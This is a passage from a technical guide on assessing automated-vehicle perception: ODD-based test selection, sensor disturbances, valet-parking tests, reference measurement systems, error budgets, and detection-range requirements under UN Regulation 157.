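Testing only the extremes works for speed and distance, but not for appearance, because nobody can reliably rank appearances from easy to hard. In the IIHS pedestrian trials, the Mazda slowed for a pedestrian in plain black clothing but not for one wearing reflective strips, which most people would have expected to be easier to detect. An assessor who tests perception only at the supposed extremes may therefore miss a failure in the middle of the range.

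Tests at the edge of the ODD are still useful because the system has to change its behaviour there. If the declared limit is 10 mm of rain an hour, the car should drive normally in 9 mm and detect the motorcycle in time. In 12 mm, it should recognise that it has left the ODD and respond safely. A test at 5 mm would not show whether the car makes this change.

The new UN regulation, not yet in force, makes coverage of the ODD part of the safety case. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes its main provisions, though Foretellix sells test software and so has an interest in strict requirements. The manufacturer must explain how it selects scenarios to give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and which metrics and targets it uses. Assessors consider simulation, track and road tests together, and too little coverage can be a reason to reject the safety case.

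The provisions that Foretellix quotes let the manufacturer choose the coverage metric. The 20-test plan scores 100% if the metric counts pairs and at most 44% if it counts triples, so an assessor can learn little from a coverage figure without knowing what it counts.

### Perception disturbances

The values in a test plan describe the road scene, but a sensor can fail for reasons that this description leaves out. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's framework therefore separates disturbances in perception from those in traffic (another car cuts in) and in the vehicle's motion (forces on the body or tyres push it off course). It identifies perception disturbances from the physics of each sensor instead of waiting for test drives to reveal them.

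The mechanisms that the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association analyses for cameras include a partly hidden image, low contrast and overexposure. For lidar, they include weak returns from the object, noise, and reflections from raindrops. Radar has problems with echoes that bounce off the road surface, echoes from surrounding structures, and large differences in signal strength, as when a lorry's echo masks a motorcycle's. Blind spots form a separate category, because no sensor can detect an object that something else completely blocks.

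A track can reproduce some of these disturbances much better than others:

| Disturbance | Effect on perception | Reproduction on a track |
|---|---|---|
| Low reflectivity | A dark, matt object returns little light to the lidar | Easy: change the target's surface |
| Occlusion | A vehicle or wall hides the object until late | Easy: park a lorry or use a moving vehicle |
| Dirt | A film hides part of the camera image and weakens lidar pulses | Fairly easy: apply a film of known density |
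| Glare | The camera overexposes the area around the sun | Possible, but only briefly and in one direction |
| Rain | Drops reflect lidar pulses and reduce contrast | Partial: sprinklers wet a limited stretch |

The difficulty in testing glare is mainly timing. The motorcycle is close to the horizon in the camera image, so the sun has to be low and almost directly behind it, and the straight has to point roughly west. Near sunset around the equinox, the sun at Munich's latitude sinks about 10 degrees an hour, so it is between 8 and 3 degrees above the horizon for only half an hour. That is perhaps enough time for six runs, and cloud can spoil the whole session. A strong lamp behind the target is easier to schedule, but it does not light the sky and the road surface as the sun does.

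Artificial rain is difficult to produce over a long enough distance. At 130 km/h the car must have the motorcycle on its object list at 127 metres, so the rain has to fall along all 127 metres. If sprinklers cover only the last 30 metres, the lidar pulse travels mostly through dry air, and the test is too easy. Drop size also matters, because a few large drops scatter light differently from the same amount of water in fine drops. Spray from a lorry's wheels is even harder to repeat, because it depends on the lorry, the water on the road and the wind.

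A realistic radar test needs the unwanted echoes that crash barriers, gantries and sometimes tunnel walls produce on a motorway. An open track produces few of them. A test planner can put a length of real barrier beside the motorcycle, which costs money but is straightforward. Without one, the test leaves out a main reason why a stationary motorcycle is hard for radar to pick out.

Assessors can't leave all this to simulation, because they would then need proof that the simulator reproduces the disturbances. The Japanese framework devotes more than 60 pages to that question. The EU regulation requires tests in different environmental conditions within the ODD and a demonstration of "adequate robustness" of perception in adverse ones. It gives no rain rate or sun angle, so assessors have to decide how much to stage physically and how much to accept on documentary evidence.

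The most useful disturbances for an unannounced test are those that are easy to set up. An assessor can change a motorcycle's surface, park a lorry in front of it, or put a film of dirt over one sensor within minutes and without telling the developer. Glare and rain tests are harder to keep secret, because the developer can often predict glare from the calendar and rain from the presence of sprinklers.

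### Small objects in car parks

The European Commission's 2026 rules for automated valet parking contain a detailed example of tests derived from an ODD. In valet parking, the driver leaves the car at a drop-off point and the car finds a space by itself, at no more than 30 km/h. The ODD is small and nearly all its hazards are close by, so the tests mainly check what the car can detect around corners and near the floor.

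The manufacturer declares a "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the feature can detect and react to. Testers first place this object around the parked car, which must not set off. They then place it in the car's path, where the car has to stop and may continue only once the object is gone. Where the car park has such features, the positions are:

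- in the middle of the path, at least one car length from the parking space
- behind a curve
- at the top of a downward ramp, and on the flat floor just beyond its foot
- at the foot of an upward ramp, and on the flat floor just beyond its top
- in the centre of a parking space
- behind a curve on a ramp

The four positions at the ends of ramps have to be within a metre of the change in slope. As a car approaches the top of a downward ramp, its sensors point straight ahead while the floor drops away, so a small object just past the edge is partly below their line of sight. At the foot of an upward ramp, the software has to separate the object from the rising floor behind it.

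The curve tests the planner as well as the sensors. With the braking and delay assumed for the motorway car, a car at 30 km/h needs about 10 metres to stop. If a wall hides the object until it is 5 metres away, the car cannot stop in time, even with perfect detection, unless it has already slowed to about 19 km/h.

The manufacturer influences the difficulty of its own test, which is an obvious weakness. A system that reliably detects only adults could pass if the manufacturer declared a small adult as its smallest relevant object. Other provisions limit this influence. The feature must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, and the 2022 regulation calls for special attention to children and prams in car parks. An authority could therefore challenge a declaration that leaves out toddlers. It may also add conditions to these tests, and it sets the pass and fail criteria.

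Two further tests target the sensors. In one, testers cover whichever sensors watch the path ahead, and the car must react safely. In the other, they place objects whose properties exploit known limits of the sensors, such as a very uniform surface, weak contrast with the background, or high reflectivity. This second test is the easiest to keep from the developer because the regulation specifies only the objects' properties, so testers could use a mirror, a grey box on a grey floor, or a sheet of polished steel.

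### Location as part of the domain

The 2022 EU regulation requires the test site's characteristics, such as road surface grip, to match the ODD. If the system needs changes to run on a track, such as different map data, the changes must be shown not to affect the results and recorded in the test report.

The tests exclude scenarios outside the ODD. The motorway system is not tested on roundabouts or pedestrian crossings, although both are on the regulation's list, and any scenario the authority adds must also fall within the ODD. This is sensible, since a failure at a roundabout is irrelevant to a system that will never encounter one. It also means that the wording of the declaration determines how many tests the manufacturer's system must undergo.

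Ciuffo and colleagues, in their guide to the regulation, say the manufacturer can describe location in general terms or name particular places, but must justify its choice to the authority. Either way, its evidence must show that the vehicle complies in the actual places where it will operate. A manufacturer that uses a general description such as "two-lane motorways" must therefore still examine the tunnels and steep gradients on a particular route.

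When the manufacturer adds a location, the approval has to be amended, which may require further tests. Suppose a driverless lorry is approved for the route from Hamburg to Hanover and the operator wants to extend it to Kassel. The extension is hillier, so the lorry will crest more rises that could hide an obstacle. The authority can use the amendment to test how the lorry responds to obstacles just beyond a rise.

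The places where an approved system operates can change without a new application for approval. The valet-parking rules require the operating manual to include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD, which would cover a new wall or a moved ramp. A motorway has roadworks every summer and no single operator who could notify the manufacturer of them, so the system has to handle such changes within its existing ODD.

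### Narrow declarations

If the ODD determines the tests, a developer can avoid hard tests by declaring a narrow ODD. For example, a developer whose system fails to detect motorcycles in rain could declare the system for dry weather only, which would remove the rain tests.

Restricting the operational design domain (ODD) is often the right thing to do. A car that refuses to drive itself in rain is safer than one that drives badly in it, and the restriction leaves the developer with a less useful product. The objection to such restrictions is stronger when the car cannot tell that it has left its ODD, because customers will then use it in conditions nobody has tested.

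The EU rules require the system to detect when a condition of its operational design domain no longer holds, and to anticipate exits from the domain where it can. At the boundary, a driverless vehicle must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means stopping in the safest possible place. Testers may bring the vehicle to its limits artificially. For a dry-weather system, they could turn on sprinklers or feed a false signal into the rain sensor. Sprinklers are the better test, because a false signal does not test whether the car can recognise rain.

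The vehicle also needs time to stop. In a minimal risk manoeuvre it should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that limit, stopping from 130 km/h takes 9 seconds and 163 metres, all of it outside the ODD. A developer who excludes rain from the ODD avoids the ordinary rain test, but if a motorcycle is standing 150 metres ahead, the car must still detect it in the rain and brake harder while it is stopping. An assessor can stage this by placing the target just beyond the point where the sprinklers begin.

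A condition can serve as an ODD boundary only if the system can recognise it in time to respond. A developer could not sensibly declare a motorway ODD "without stationary motorcycles", for example, because the system would have to detect the motorcycle to know that it had left the ODD. DGITM's scheme also requires the manufacturer to justify that a family of scenarios lies entirely outside its ODD before disregarding that family.

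A narrow ODD also means more frequent exits. A car whose ODD covers only dry roads would have to stop, or hand over to its driver, whenever it rained. The EU tests must confirm that a vehicle does not block its lane with too many minimal risk manoeuvres, so a car that the weather forces out of its ODD every hour could be refused approval. In a car park, a parking car that briefly appears to have left its ODD because of a positioning error may continue as soon as the system confirms that it is still inside.

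According to Foretellix, the global rules also require evidence that covers conditions at and beyond the boundaries of the ODD, and the manufacturer must select scenarios in which the system has to start a fallback response. The European Commission's April proposal on confirmatory tests would let assessors test outside the ODD too.

These tests can expose a developer that has used its ODD declaration to hide a weakness. The assessor should withhold when and where the car will reach the ODD boundary, because a developer who knows that the sprinklers start at the 800-metre mark could tune the car to stop there. The tests can't make a developer widen its ODD, and a car that passes them may still be unable to drive in rain.

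## Measuring the true position and speed of objects

To judge an object list, testers need to know where the objects really were. If the list puts a motorcycle 120 metres ahead, they have to find out whether the true distance at that instant was 120 metres, 119 or 125. They measure it with a set of instruments called the reference system. Engineers usually call the resulting record the ground truth, but Hoss and colleagues reserve that term for a perfect description of the world, and point out that a reference system only has to come closer to it than the system under test does. Testers still need to know how large the reference system's own errors are, or they will attribute some of them to the car.

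### From satellite signals to a distance

On a track, the usual reference system combines RTK-GNSS with an inertial unit, both in the test car and in each moving target. GNSS means satellite navigation systems such as GPS and Galileo, and RTK (real-time kinematic) is a method of correcting their errors. An ordinary receiver is often wrong by several metres, mainly from errors in the satellites' signals and delays in the atmosphere. A base station beside the track has almost the same errors, so its corrections can remove most of them. To reach centimetre accuracy, the receiver must also work out how many whole wavelengths of the radio signal lie between it and each satellite. Engineers call the result a fixed solution if the receiver succeeds, and a float solution, which is accurate to decimetres, if it can only estimate the number.

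The inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation many times a second. These measurements track the car's movement between satellite position readings and during short losses of the satellite signal. Their errors accumulate, so they need continual correction from the satellite readings.

Hajri, Doucet and colleagues (2018) describe a complete system for measuring the true positions of objects in *Automatic generation of ground truth for the evaluation of obstacle detection*. They fitted a Renault Scenic with cameras and lidars, used two Renault ZOEs as the objects to detect, and recorded data on a 3.2-kilometre track at Versailles. All three cars logged their own positions, so nobody had to mark the ZOEs by hand in the camera images.

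The satellites also provide a shared clock for the vehicles' recorders. They broadcast very accurate time, and a receiver can emit an electrical pulse at the start of every second. Hajri and colleagues used that pulse to drive a time server in each car, then let the computers settle for 12 hours before recording.

The receiver reports the position of its roof antenna, but a collision happens at the bumper. Testers therefore measure the offsets between the antenna, the inertial unit and the front of the car, and software corrects for them using the car's heading and tilt. Even a one-degree dip of the nose under braking moves an antenna 1.4 metres above the ground more than 2 cm forward relative to the wheels.

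These offsets can be measured with a tape or calculated from the car's motion. Hajri and colleagues kept the car still until the corrections had settled, then drove it through a series of manoeuvres and compared the motion recorded by each sensor with that recorded by the inertial unit. They calibrated the roof lidar by reconstructing the car's path from successive scans and fitting it to the inertial unit's path at 1,000 points.

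The next step is to find the nearest points of the two objects. Euro NCAP's *Data Acquisition And Assessment Criteria Calculation* (2026) uses 24 points for the car's outline and a box around the dummy. The distance between the car and the dummy is the shortest gap between these two shapes. For the stationary motorcycle, this gap normally runs from the car's front bumper to the back of the motorcycle's rear wheel. An object list may use another point, such as the motorcycle's centre. With a two-metre motorcycle, the list and the reference would then differ by a metre even if both were correct.

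Satellite positions are coordinates on a map, but an object list describes objects relative to the car. Suppose a target is Δx metres east and Δy metres north of the car, and the car's heading is ψ, measured anticlockwise from east. Then:

distance ahead = Δx cos ψ + Δy sin ψ

distance to the left = Δy cos ψ − Δx sin ψ

If the target is 86.6 metres east and 50 metres north of the vehicle, and the vehicle's heading is 30 degrees, the target is 100 metres straight ahead. If the reference system measures the heading as 29.9 degrees, the target's calculated position is 17 cm to the left.

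Calculating an object's speed on a bend requires an extra term, because everything around a turning car appears to swing the other way. At 130 km/h on a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a stationary motorcycle 100 metres ahead appears to move sideways at 3.6 metres a second. Some object lists may already remove this apparent motion. Testers have to know whether the list they are examining does so, or they could record a false error of 13 km/h in this example.

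Measurements must also be compared at the same instant. Cameras, lidars and satellite receivers take their readings at different times, and at 100 readings a second a car doing 130 km/h moves 36 cm between one reading and the next. Hajri and colleagues fitted smooth curves through the recorded positions and used them to estimate the position at each sensor's time stamp. Software can also reprocess a whole run afterwards, using readings from both before and after each instant, which helps most around an interruption in the satellite signal.

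Too much smoothing can hide the event testers are looking for. In *Automated Ground Truth Estimation For Automotive Radar Tracking Applications*, Scheiner, Haag and colleagues (2019) averaged satellite positions over about half a second, which suits the pedestrians and slow cyclists they were measuring. The same average would make a braking car seem to slow down a quarter of a second early, or 9 metres at 130 km/h. Euro NCAP leaves position and speed unfiltered. It filters acceleration, which is much noisier, but with a filter that causes no delay.

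### Accuracy that test protocols require

Consumer test programmes publish detailed requirements for measuring equipment. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), which covers cars that brake or steer by themselves in an emergency, requires at least the following:

| Quantity | Required accuracy |
|---|---|
| Position of car and target | 0.03 m |
| Speed of car and target | 0.1 km/h |
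| Heading of car | 0.1° |
| Turning rate of car and target | 0.1° per second |
| Forward acceleration of car and target | 0.1 m/s² |

Test laboratories must take at least 100 readings a second. ANCAP's *AEB / LSS Vulnerable Road User Systems*, the Australasian programme's protocol for 2023 to 2025, contains the same figures and adds a figure of 0.1° for the heading of the motorcycle dummy.

Both programmes require laboratories to synchronise the car and the target by satellite time stamps, but set no limit in milliseconds. This is good enough for their purpose, since time stamps from two working receivers agree to well under a millisecond. However, the programmes score how a car brakes or steers, so they do not record an object list. If an assessor adds one, its time stamps come from another clock, inside the ADS, which these requirements do not cover.

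The required recording is also too short for a perception test at motorway speed. Euro NCAP normally starts a test 4 seconds before the predicted collision, and laboratories start recording half a second before that. At 130 km/h, the car is 162 metres from the motorcycle when recording starts. If the motorcycle entered the object list at 200 metres, the recording would miss that moment.

A stationary target is simpler to measure. ANCAP requires instruments in a target only if it rides on a self-propelled platform. For the motorcycle target, testers can hold a receiver at the rear wheel until it has an accurate position, then remove it. They should repeat the measurement after the run, because wind can move a foam dummy.

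### An error budget at 60 km/h

An error budget lists each source of error and its effect on the final result. Suppose the car is travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second) and the target is 100 metres ahead.

If the clock on the object list differs from the reference clock by 20 milliseconds, the testers will compare two positions of the car that are 0.33 metres apart (16.7 × 0.02). A heading error of 0.1° shifts the target sideways by 0.17 metres (100 × tan 0.1°). Satellite errors are much smaller, at about 2 cm for the car and 2 cm for the target:

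| Source | Assumed error | Effect on distance ahead | Sideways effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's position | 2 cm | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
| Target's position | 2 cm | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
| Clock | 20 ms | 0.33 m | None |
| Heading | 0.1° | Almost none | 0.17 m |
| Combined | | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |

Each combined figure is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which is the usual rule for independent errors. Perfect satellite positions would barely change either figure, but reducing the clock error to 1 millisecond would cut the distance error from 33 cm to about 3 cm.

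An afternoon spent synchronising the clocks can therefore improve accuracy more than buying a better satellite receiver, especially at higher speeds and longer distances. At 130 km/h, a 20-millisecond timing error produces a position error of 0.72 metres. Hajri and colleagues considered motorway traffic with closing speeds of up to 70 metres a second and concluded that the clocks had to agree to within a millisecond.

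A constant clock error is hard to notice because it has the same effect in every run, so averaging ten runs does not reduce it. Testers can detect it by driving past a surveyed mark at different speeds. An error of 20 milliseconds shifts the car's measured position by 17 cm at 30 km/h and by 50 cm at 90 km/h. A badly measured antenna offset produces the same shift at both speeds.

Mismatches of a few milliseconds are probably common inside cars. In *Standalone and RTK GNSS on 30,000 km of North American Highways*, Reid, Pervez and colleagues (2019) compared an ordinary production receiver with a much better one. The production receiver's typical error was about 20 cm larger along the road than across it. They suggested that the cause might be a delay of 5 milliseconds, which they considered "not unreasonable" for signals on a car's internal network. At 110 km/h, such a delay would account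 for 15 of the 20 cm.

Testers also need to know what the time stamp on an object list refers to. Suppose the software takes 100 milliseconds to turn sensor data into a list. At 130 km/h, the car covers 3.6 metres in that time. If the stamp gives the time when the list came out, a correct measurement will appear to place the motorcycle 3.6 metres too far away. The delay matters for safety, since the planner cannot use an entry that has not arrived, but the developer would have to fix it differently from an error in judging distance. Testers should therefore ask for both the time when the sensors took their readings and the time when the list reached the planner.

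A heading error causes a position error that grows with distance, just as a clock error causes one that grows with speed. Equipment that only just meets the Euro NCAP heading requirement of 0.1° could place the motorcycle 26 cm too far to one side at 150 metres. That rarely matters for a motorcycle in the middle of a lane, but it could for one parked close to the lane marking. A common way to measure heading is with two antennas on the roof. If they are 2 metres apart, the receivers have to measure the antennas' relative position to within 3.5 millimetres to achieve 0.1°.

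Hajri and colleagues' analysis leads to a similar conclusion. They assumed position errors of 2 cm, a heading error of 0.1° and a distance of up to 50 metres, and calculated that the typical error in the target's relative position would be at most 12 cm. In their formula, the heading error accounts for about 95% of the squared error along each axis. Their heading assumption was cautious, because they list their own equipment's heading accuracy as 0.01°. With that value, the formula gives less than 4 cm.

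Speed has its own budget. The simplest way to calculate it is to divide the distance between two positions by the time between them. If the positions are 0.1 seconds apart and each is uncertain by 2 cm, the uncertainty in speed is:

√(0.02² + 0.02²) ÷ 0.1 = 0.28 m/s

That is about 1 km/h, ten times what the protocols allow. The calculation assumes the two position errors are unrelated, but errors a tenth of a second apart are often similar and partly cancel out, so the real figure is usually smaller.

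Calculating speed from positions a full second apart would reduce the uncertainty to 0.1 km/h, but a car braking at 6 metres per second squared loses almost 22 km/h in that time, so the result would average over a large change. Better systems measure speed more directly, from the change in frequency of the satellite signals and from the inertial unit. Hajri and colleagues put the limit on the error in a target's relative speed at 0.30 metres a second. This limit assumes extreme values that they stress never occur together in real driving, with the cars closing at 130 km/h while one of them turns at 57 degrees a second.

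### Accuracy on public roads

A test track has open sky and a base station beside it, whereas motorways have bridges, cuttings, trees and lorries that can block or reflect satellite signals.

Reid and colleagues, who worked for Ford, analysed 27,500 kilometres of driving in the United States and Canada in 2018, mostly on highways. Their reference was a survey-grade system with two receivers and an inertial unit, which received corrections over the mobile phone network. Engineers often use this type of system for vehicle testing. The system's own estimate of its horizontal error was below 10 cm for only 55% of positions and more than a metre for 5%.

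The errors fell into three groups, corresponding to fixed solutions, float solutions, and ordinary positioning where the corrections or the signal had failed. A tester can therefore keep the positions with a fixed solution and discard or flag the rest, as Reid and colleagues did when they judged the production receiver. But this leaves out the places with bridges and tall buildings, where perception may also be harder. A similar system would probably do better today, because theirs used only the American and Russian satellites and calculated every position in real time.

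Reprocessing GPS and inertial data after the drive can recover much of the lost accuracy. For *Real-time Kinematic Ground Truth for the Oxford RobotCar Dataset* (2020), Maddern, Pascoe and colleagues reprocessed 72 drives along a 10-kilometre route through Oxford, using a base station about 8 kilometres from the centre. They report typical errors below 15 cm horizontally and 0.1° in heading. On one drive, the positions calculated live had been wrong by more than a metre in each horizontal direction, and the heading by almost 2.5°. That heading error alone would move the calculated position of a motorcycle 100 metres ahead by more than 4 metres, into the next lane.

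The Oxford team also withheld the true positions for seven drives whose sensor recordings were already public, including drives at night, in snow and in bright sun, for use in a future benchmark. The data were meant for testing whether a car can determine its own location, but an assessor could withhold the true positions of objects in the same way. A developer could then run its software on a recording of a motorcycle without seeing the motorcycle's true position.

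In a tunnel, the satellite signal is lost and the position has to be calculated from the inertial unit alone. Hajri and colleagues report that their system, after reprocessing, was accurate to 2 cm with a normal signal, 10 cm after a 60-second interruption and 60 cm after 300 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car covers 2.2 kilometres in 60 seconds, so equipment of this quality can provide a useful reference in most road tunnels. Their system used fibre-optic gyroscopes, and cheaper inertial units drift faster.

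### Objects without receivers

However accurate it is, this method only locates road users that carry a receiver, which excludes almost everyone on a public road. It also fails in places such as underground car parks, where a car may never receive a satellite signal at all. Testers then have to observe the objects from outside:

| Source | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside lidar or cameras | Long-term recording of one stretch of road | Fixed location |
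| Drone with a camera | Dense traffic where vehicles hide one another | Bridges, trees and bad weather |
| Optical tracking | Car parks and other small areas | Needs many cameras, and markers on every object |
| Extra sensors on the test car | Any road the car can use | Same viewpoint as the tested sensors |
| Human labelling | Checking software against recorded data | Limited to what the sensors recorded |

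Roadside sensors view traffic from a different angle than the car does, so they may see a motorcycle that a lorry hides from the car. Their software also has an easier task than the car's, because it can learn one fixed background in great detail. Hoss and colleagues regard this deliberate overfitting as an advantage in a reference system, although it would be a defect in the car. The roadside sensors still need to be checked, and researchers have used drones and helicopters to do this. Fixed sensors are also less suitable for unannounced tests because developers know where they are.

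A drone shows clearly how vehicles are arranged, and people spot mistakes in an object list more easily by comparing it with video from above than with satellite data. Its measurements become less accurate as it covers more road. If an image 3,840 pixels wide shows 400 metres of motorway, each pixel covers about 10 cm. At 30 images a second, a car doing 130 km/h moves 1.2 metres between images, so the drone's clock needs as much care as the other clocks.

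Optical tracking uses several fixed cameras to follow reflective markers, and can be accurate to millimetres over a small area. It would suit the valet-parking tests, where a few centimetres may determine whether a small object lies just beyond the top of a ramp. Many of these systems use infrared light, as lidar does, so the markers could make an object easier for the car to detect. Testers should place the markers out of the car sensors' view.

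Developers of driver assistance often use extra sensors mounted on the test car because they can go anywhere the car goes. These are less useful for an ADS because, as Hoss and colleagues point out, automated vehicles often already carry the best sensors available, so there may be no better sensors to compare them with.

In human labelling, people go through the recorded camera images or lidar points and mark every road user, usually with help from software. Unlike the car, labellers can look ahead in the recording. A stationary motorcycle that is only a few dark pixels at 150 metres is obvious at 40, and a labeller can trace it back to the earlier images. Moving objects are harder to trace back. The work is also slow, and Scheiner and colleagues describe labelling radar data as particularly tedious and expensive, even for experts. Radar echoes come mostly from the edges of an object that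 face the sensor, so a labeller has to guess where the object's centre is.

Scheiner and colleagues instead put a satellite receiver and an inertial unit in a backpack, with an antenna on the wearer's hat. Software then assigned every radar echo close to the recorded position to the pedestrian or cyclist. When they checked the result against hand labels, 99.5% of the assigned echoes were correct, and the software had found 99.6% of the person's echoes. In one recording with a disturbed satellite signal, it found only 86% using satellite positions alone, but almost 98% with the inertial unit. The researchers first had to retune the inertial unit's software, because its standard settings worked poorly with the unsteady way people walk.

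### Reference sensors with the same weaknesses

Even a very accurate reference sensor is unsuitable if it fails under the same conditions as the sensor being tested. For example, if a low sun keeps the car's camera from detecting a motorcycle, a more expensive reference camera on the roof faces the same sun and may miss it too. Both object lists then omit the motorcycle, and the comparison records no error.

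Suppose the car and the reference sensor each miss the motorcycle in one run out of 100. If the misses are unrelated, about 1% of the car's failures will go undetected, but if the same glare causes both, all of them will. The reference sensor has a 99% detection rate in either case, so testers could not tell the two cases apart from its data sheet.

The problem is most obvious when the reference comes from the sensors being tested, as it does in most human labelling. Hoss and colleagues find this acceptable for testing only the software, because the labels show what the software could have inferred from the data. But it leaves no independent reference for checking the sensors and their mounting positions. A labeller cannot mark a motorcycle that neither the camera nor the lidar recorded, and someone who labels images from a badly aligned camera may reproduce the error in the labels.

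The car's own viewpoint causes a similar gap. A lorry that hides the motorcycle from the car's sensors usually hides it from any other sensor on the car. A drone would record the motorcycle, which would then seem to be missing from the car's list of objects. The pass criteria determine whether this counts against the car, but testers can only consider the question if the reference includes the motorcycle.

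Developers can also use a majority vote among a car's own sensor systems as the reference, a proposal described by Hoss and colleagues. If the lidar and the camera both detect a car and the radar does not, the radar is probably wrong. The method needs no extra equipment and could be used over enormous distances in customers' cars, but in 2021 Hoss and colleagues knew of no published trial on real vehicle data. The method fails when most of the sensors share a weakness. For example, two cameras that miss a motorcycle in low sun could outvote the one radar that detects it.

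Rain, darkness and a motorcycle's matt black paint have practically no effect on satellite positioning, so its errors are mostly unrelated to those of cameras, radar and lidar. Tunnels are an exception, because the satellite signal disappears just as the camera has to adjust to a sudden change in light and the radar starts to receive echoes from the walls.

Reference systems can also make rare mistakes. With a few dozen track runs, testers can check every surprising result by hand. Hoss and colleagues warn that over thousands of hours of road data, rare reference errors become likely enough to matter. Some of the failures recorded for the car will then be caused by reference errors.

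### Equipment that changes the target

Mounting part of the reference system on the target can alter the test. A metal receiver box on a foam motorcycle would add to its radar echo and could make the motorcycle easier to detect. If the motorcycle is stationary, testers can remove the receiver before the run. A moving dummy can have its instruments in the low platform underneath it, but a real pedestrian has to wear them.

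Scheiner and colleagues tested how much their backpack changed radar measurements. They recorded a pedestrian and a cyclist with and without it, and compared properties such as the strength of the echo, the number of detections, the spread of measured speeds and the apparent size. Only two differences were statistically significant. The pedestrian appeared slightly thicker from front to back, as expected, and the cyclist's echoes showed a wider spread of speeds. The second result was surprising because a backpack should add to the part of the body that moves least. The team suspected that the cyclist had ridden at different speeds.

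They concluded that the equipment introduced a bias but probably did not make the data less relevant, since any ordinary backpack would have a similar effect. This is reasonable for radar, but they did not test cameras, which may be affected more because a hat with an antenna changes a person's outline. In the IIHS trials, reflective strips alone made one car miss a pedestrian. Testers can check for such effects by repeating some runs without the equipment and using a drone or a roadside sensor as the reference.

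In that system, the backpack communicated with the car by Wi-Fi. In an approval test, any such link should send data only to the testers' own recorder, because an ADS that could read the signal could get the target's position without detecting it.

### The vehicle as a witness in its own test

Approval rules for road tests allow a much less independent source, the vehicle's own measurements. Annex 6 of United Nations Regulation 157 lists 13 kinds of data that testers must record on public roads. Many concern other road users, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead and its relative speed, and the positions and speeds of vehicles in the next lane. The measuring equipment must not disturb the vehicle. Testers may use the vehicle's internal measurements instead of external equipment if the tolerances of those measurements have been assessed.

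This concession is sensible because nobody can put a receiver in every car on a motorway. But the internal measurements come from the perception system, which is part of what the test is meant to assess. The regulation requires a quantitative check of the time gap to the vehicle ahead. Suppose the car is doing 130 km/h and its object list puts that vehicle 60 metres ahead when it is really 50. The planner and the testers would then both rely on a gap of 1.7 seconds when the true gap is 1.4.

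Assessing the tolerances is therefore the main safeguard, but Annex 6 does not specify who must do it, what method to use, or how large the tolerances may be. The road test takes place only after the car has passed its track tests, so an assessor can compare the object list with a satellite reference on the track, at various distances and speeds, and then apply the results on the road. If the list is accurate to within 2 metres at a distance of 60 metres, the time gap at 130 km/h is accurate to within about 0.06 seconds. This figure holds only for conditions like those on the track, so a tolerance established on a dry afternoon may be too small for a wet night.

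A tolerance also applies only to objects the car has detected. If the car misses a motorcycle, its data contain no distance to correct and show an empty lane. Internal data can therefore support a check of following distance, but they are not evidence that the car detected everything around it.

An assessor can close much of this gap cheaply. A small camera behind the windscreen, with its own recorder and clock, would reveal most vehicles that the system missed, even if it could not measure their distance well. It would also meet the requirement to minimise visible changes to the car. For precise measurements, the technical service could send its own motorcycle into the traffic carrying a satellite receiver. Following a motorcycle is one of the recommended road scenarios, and the developer would not need to know which motorcycle carried the receiver.

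Consumer programmes already have a workable rule for checking data that a manufacturer supplies. Under the ANCAP protocol, the manufacturer provides the coordinates of the car's outline, and the laboratory also measures it. If the two agree to within 10 millimetres, the laboratory uses the manufacturer's figures; otherwise it uses its own. In Euro NCAP tests, the laboratory supplies the recorded data channels, and Euro NCAP calculates the distances and impact speeds itself.

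The same programmes let manufacturers observe the preparations. Euro NCAP encourages them to check the set-up, but forbids them to change anything that would influence the test, and can remove a representative who does so repeatedly. In an unannounced test, this check would have to exclude the target. The manufacturer could inspect the receiver, offsets and clock in its own car the day before, and the assessor could choose the scenario afterwards. Every scenario needs the same equipment in the car, so the manufacturer could not infer the scenario from the installation.

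## Deciding whether perception passed

After each run, an assessor can judge both the vehicle's behaviour and the object list, and the two verdicts can differ. The behaviour verdict depends on whether the car stopped before the motorcycle or hit it. The assessor judges the object list by comparing it with the ground truth to see whether the motorcycle appeared early enough, in the right place and with the right speed.

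Suppose a manufacturer declares that its system detects a motorcycle at 150 metres, but on the track the system adds the motorcycle to its object list only at 130 metres. Half a second later the car brakes at 5.9 metres per second squared and stops about a metre short of the motorcycle. The car's behaviour passes, although the system detected the motorcycle 20 metres closer than declared. On a wet road that limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car would hit the motorcycle at about 73 km/h after the same late detection.

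Perception can also pass a test that the car fails. Suppose the list shows the motorcycle at 200 metres with the correct type, position and speed, but the planner waits three seconds before it acts on a stationary object, to avoid braking for objects that aren't there. The car then has 92 metres left, brakes at 6 metres per second squared and hits the motorcycle at about 51 km/h. More training pictures of motorcycles would not help, because the fault is in the planner.

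An authority should not approve a car that hits the motorcycle, whatever its object list contained. Assessing the list is still useful because the result can be applied to other conditions, whereas a successful stop shows only what happened in that run. An assessor who knows that the car detected the motorcycle at 130 metres can calculate what would happen at another speed or on a wet road.

### The required detection range

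The distance at which a car must detect a stationary object has two parts. While the system reacts, for *t* seconds, the car travels at its full speed *v* and covers *vt*. It then brakes at a constant rate *a*, which takes *v/a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2. Together:

d = vt + v²/2a

At 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second), the car needs 148 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.5 seconds. It travels 18 metres during the delay and 130 metres while braking. The earlier figure of 127 metres was based on firmer braking, at 6 metres per second squared.

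United Nations Regulation 157 sets minimum detection ranges that follow nearly the same formula:

| Top speed | Formula | Minimum range in the regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 36 m | 46 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 60 m |
| 100 km/h | 91 m | 90 m |
| 120 km/h | 128 m | 130 m |
| 130 km/h | 148 m | 150 m |

The regulation gives the braking rate of 5 metres per second squared but not the delay. Assuming a delay of half a second reproduces the regulation's figures to within 3 metres at speeds of 70 km/h and above.

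On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it would need 235 metres to stop from 130 km/h. The regulation therefore requires the system to lower its top speed when grip or detection range falls. With the same braking and a range of 150 metres, the formula allows about 103 km/h. If heavy rain cuts the range to 100 metres but the car can still brake at 5 metres per second squared, the formula allows about 105 km/h.

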